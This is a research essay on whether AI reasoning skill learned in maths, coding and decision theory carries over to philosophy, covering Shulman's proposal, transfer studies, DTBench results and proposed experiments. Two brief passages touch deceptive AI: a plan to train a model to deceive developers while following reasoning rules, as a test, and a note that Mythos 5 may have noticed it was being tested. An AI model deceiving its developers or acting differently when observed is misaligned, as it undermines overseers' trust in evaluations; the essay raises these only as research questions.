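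Wide reflective equilibrium would meet many of these objections better than the narrow version, but it is much harder to score, because the formula can include background theories only after someone decides which ones to accept and what they imply. McPherson argues in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* that the method doesn't help with philosophers' actual disputes about method, such as whether to trust intuitions about unrealistic cases. Scanlon largely accepts the charge that the wide method is empty because it allows every kind of argument to compete. But the method still rules out exempting any class of judgments from revision or dismissing any class before reflection begins. A developer could test a model for this openness by giving it a strong argument against its favourite principle, then an equally strong one against its favourite judgment, and checking whether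 it ever revises either.

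## Whether skill in checkable fields carries over to philosophy

Nobody can look up how much weight a model should give an intuition against a simple principle. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, described an indirect way to choose rules for such judgements. Developers would find out which rules of reasoning work best on questions with known answers, then use those rules on questions without known answers.

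### Shulman's proposal

Developers would first write the rules in plain language. Shulman's examples include asking whether you would accept an argument if it favoured the other political side, and stating a hypothesis before looking at the data. A judge model can check whether an answer follows such rules, so developers can train models on different sets of rules and compare the models' accuracy. Shulman wants the winning set to be as small and simple as possible, because a huge rulebook could contain the answers to the test. Developers would also train a model to deceive them while obeying the rules, to see whether the rules expose it.

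Bentham's Bulldog calls this "the Carl plan" and describes a version with several superintelligent AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution". The constitutions might differ in how much they trust intuitions, or in whether they favor judgments about cases or general principles. The AIs that do best in mathematics, science and forecasting would then answer the philosophical questions.

The argument has four premises:

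1. Some rules of reasoning produce more accurate answers than others.
2. Tests on questions with known answers can identify the best rules.
3. The rules that work best on those questions also work best in philosophy.
4. An AI that follows the best rules will reach the right philosophical answers, or at least better ones than people do.

Science provides good evidence that rules affect accuracy. Shulman says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals may replicate, whereas studies that a journal accepted before anyone knew the results replicate about as often as they should. Identifying the best rules is harder, because the candidate that scores best among hundreds may have done so partly by luck, but developers can retest it on fresh questions. The serious doubts are whether the same rules work in philosophy and whether good rules are enough.

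### Two kinds of philosophical competence

The proposal is most convincing for questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet check. In the discussion of *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term weak philosophical competence for skill at these questions, such as whether a planned AI system would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible. Strong philosophical competence also covers questions that no observation seems able to settle, such as what makes a moral claim true.

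Cotton-Barratt expects AI systems to have some weak competence by the time they approach strong superintelligence. Weak competence is useful for many tasks, and developers can select for it in small artificial settings where they have answers that the model lacks. Cotton-Barratt is much less confident that strong competence will follow.

Shulman suggests validating the chosen rules by testing whether an AI with only the data of 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. Success would be impressive, but it would be weak evidence of competence in philosophy, because physicists later confirmed quantum mechanics by experiment, while no experiment has shown whether utilitarianism is true.

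Weak competence could still resolve parts of many moral disputes. Shulman recalls people arguing that women should be barred from a profession because they didn't want to enter it, which would have made the ban pointless. Opponents of reform also made false predictions about the harm it would do. An AI that was good only at facts and logic could expose both mistakes. It would help less with the case of the man on the bridge, where people who agree about how many will die still disagree about whether to push him.

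### Starting intuitions

Suppose two AIs follow the same rules and know the same science, but one starts with the intuition that a fish's pain matters as much as equal pain in a person, and the other that it hardly matters. They would get the same scores in physics, mathematics and forecasting, so those scores would give no reason to trust one over the other. Each could reason carefully from its own starting point and the two might never agree. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics may be like this.

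Tests in checkable fields would sometimes favour one moral view over another, perhaps for a bad reason. In physics, simple general principles usually beat untrained intuitions about particular cases. An AI selected for its skill in physics might carry that preference into ethics and give up its reluctance to push the man off the bridge in the trolley problem. But in grammar, when a simple rule conflicts with fluent speakers' sense that a sentence is wrong, the rule is usually mistaken. Developers would therefore have to decide whether ethics is more like physics or grammar, which they can't learn from an AI's high score in either subject.

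Bentham's Bulldog replies that training for superintelligence might produce intuitions that are accurate in general. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and an AI might not have that limitation. This would help where neglecting scale is clearly a mistake, as in estimating how many people an epidemic will kill. But philosophers dispute whether enough mild headaches could outweigh one death, and someone who thinks they couldn't isn't necessarily failing to picture the number.

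Evolution offers a more hopeful comparison. It gave people a general capacity for reasoning without selecting for the ability to solve philosophical problems such as Newcomb's problem, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks people used that capacity to discover philosophical truths. Training AI on checkable tasks might also produce a general capacity for reasoning that it can apply to philosophy. However, philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, so the comparison gives more reason to expect AI to match us than to expect it to settle our disputes.

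Developers could add moral questions on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. This would rule out monstrous starting points, but it wouldn't help choose between theories that agree about the easy cases.

### Transfer from mathematics and coding

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites research suggesting that learning mathematics improves people's general reasoning, and asks whether training on mathematics does the same for language models. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), how far such training generalizes is still "actively debated".

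In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on maths problems raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9% to 24% with one problem set and 21% with another, but made it worse at coding. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), by contrast, training a small model on any of four subjects improved its maths, but its performance on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless it was trained on those. Maths may improve so readily because models' initial training includes so much of it that almost any further training in reasoning brings out their mathematical ability. If so, improvement in maths is a poor guide to what would happen in philosophy.

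These experiments only measured transfer between checkable fields. *MoReBench* (2025), which grades moral reasoning with rubrics, comes closer to philosophy. Models' scores on maths, coding and general reasoning tests were poor predictors of their scores on it. Their answers averaged 85% on avoiding harmful outcomes but 65%, their lowest score, on the logical process of moral reasoning. This is discouraging because one would expect mathematical training to improve logic most.

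But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed the benchmark and concluded that its sceptical result was partly due to the wording and coverage of the rubrics. Grading errors also weaken correlations, so the true correlation with mathematical skill may be stronger than the measured one. Companies also train their models on many things, so comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of training on maths.

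### Decision theory skills and attitudes

DTBench, the decision-theory test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, lies between mathematics and philosophy. Its 407 capability questions have definite answers, while its other 130 record a model's attitudes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of each. In one capability question, Alice is about to play a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model must say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. One attitude question asks whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself or defect against it.

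Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, far above the 40% that Epoch AI says random guessing would get. On the index's other two tests, which cover rating critiques and consistency, Cooper and colleagues found that the best models were still well below the maximum score in August 2026. We would expect this gap if skill carried over mainly to the parts of philosophy that resemble mathematics, since someone who knows a decision theory's rules can often work out its advice step by step. But the gap may also exist because the other two tests are harder.

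Models that do better on the capability questions also tend to favour evidential decision theory over causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory is the one-boxer's principle of choosing the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 confirms the earlier finding of this correlation. It also reports that both skill and agreement with the evidential theory rise when models use more computation for thinking.

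The models may actually be following functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if deciding for everyone who runs the same decision procedure. If so, their answers don't show that better reasoners discover that the evidential theory is right. Anthropic found 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90, it concluded that the functional and evidential theories agreed, and it followed them. In the other 12, it concluded that they disagreed, and it chose the functional theory's answer in 10. No expert checked what the functional theory implied in these cases. Mythos 5 may also have been influenced by noticing that it was in a test.

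Models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, found that all seven leading models tested took one box in Newcomb's problem. Its author then asked whether they would still do so if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box then yields about $991 on average, and taking both yields about $1,010. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok did the same calculation and still took one. The post suggests that the original agreement might come from the models' training texts, the tastes of human raters, or one-boxing being correct, among other explanations.

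### How a scored game changed a model's views

Training on a game with an exact score can change a model's philosophical opinions directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 repeatedly played against copies of itself. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1.

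The researchers generated 16 attempts at a time and scored each by its average result against the other 15. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, the defectors average about 1.07 points and the cooperators about −0.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though each attempt would score 1 point if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all defected.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential theory's recommendation to the causal theory's, and two moved the other way. The researchers deliberately made the effect easy to produce, so it may be much weaker in ordinary training.

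The experiment is a reason for caution about Shulman's proposal, because the direction of the change depended on how the researchers scored the game. If they had scored each attempt against a copy that made the same choice, cooperation would have earned 1 point and defection nothing, and Kimi might have moved towards the rival theory. Neither scoring method could show which theory is right, just as the payout in Newcomb's problem can't.

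### Human-like fallacies in stronger models

A model that gets better at checkable tasks may also keep making the same reasoning mistakes as people. Suppose, for example, that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, but about 60% of people say it does, apparently because hearing about Sally's king makes them forget that the second possibility could still be true.

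In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) generated 383 problems on which a theory of human reasoning predicts that people will commit a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. The models answered 41% correctly on average. Their accuracy did not correlate with their position on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. But higher-ranked models tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched the predicted human fallacies, with a correlation of 0.36.

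That correlation is modest, and it concerns the kind of mistakes models made rather than the number. It still matters for philosophy because human raters are likely to miss errors they would make themselves. Reversing the order of the premises prevented many of the fallacies, so developers could check for them by reordering premises.

Richardson and colleagues tested models no newer than early 2025 and limited the reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thinking, or perhaps 1,800 words. Newer models seem to reason more carefully, given their near-perfect DTBench scores, but they still make logical mistakes on the index's consistency test. The fallacy study would be easy to repeat on these models because it cost less than $1,000 and its software can generate new problems.

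### An experiment to measure transfer

Researchers could train copies of one model in different ways and see how each copy's philosophical judgment changes. They would train one copy on maths by reinforcement learning, another on coding, and a third on a task that needs little reasoning, such as reformatting documents. They would train a fourth to imitate written maths solutions, a comparison that *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also includes. Every copy would rate LMCA's critiques before and after training, much as Dhoot and colleagues had their cautious models do.

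The researchers would first have to teach every copy the answer format. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a small model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. Its score on a standard maths test rose from 13% to 55% after it imitated examples, but the original score was low largely because the model hadn't presented its answers as the test required. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, which is better evidence of transfer. The copies would also need a token limit high enough for them to finish reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off one Qwen model's reasoning before it reached most of its ratings. Maths training could make a model reason at greater length, so a tight limit might make a better judge look worse.

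If the maths-trained copy improved more than the others, skill would have carried over to judging arguments as experts do. To go further and test Shulman's proposal, researchers could write 20 sets of reasoning rules, rank them by a model's accuracy on checkable questions, and have philosophers who don't know which rules were used rate essays written under each set. With 20 sets, a correlation between accuracy and the philosophers' ratings below about 0.45 could easily be chance. A simpler first test would be to choose the best rules using maths and coding alone, then see whether they also work best in forecasting. If they don't, there is little reason to expect them to work best in philosophy.

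Researchers could test the objection about starting intuitions by giving several copies of a model the same rules but different moral views, then letting them reason at length. If the copies came to agree, their starting points might matter less than critics fear, although the agreement could also come from their shared training texts. If they still disagreed but scored equally well on every checkable question, a developer couldn't use those scores to decide which copy to trust.
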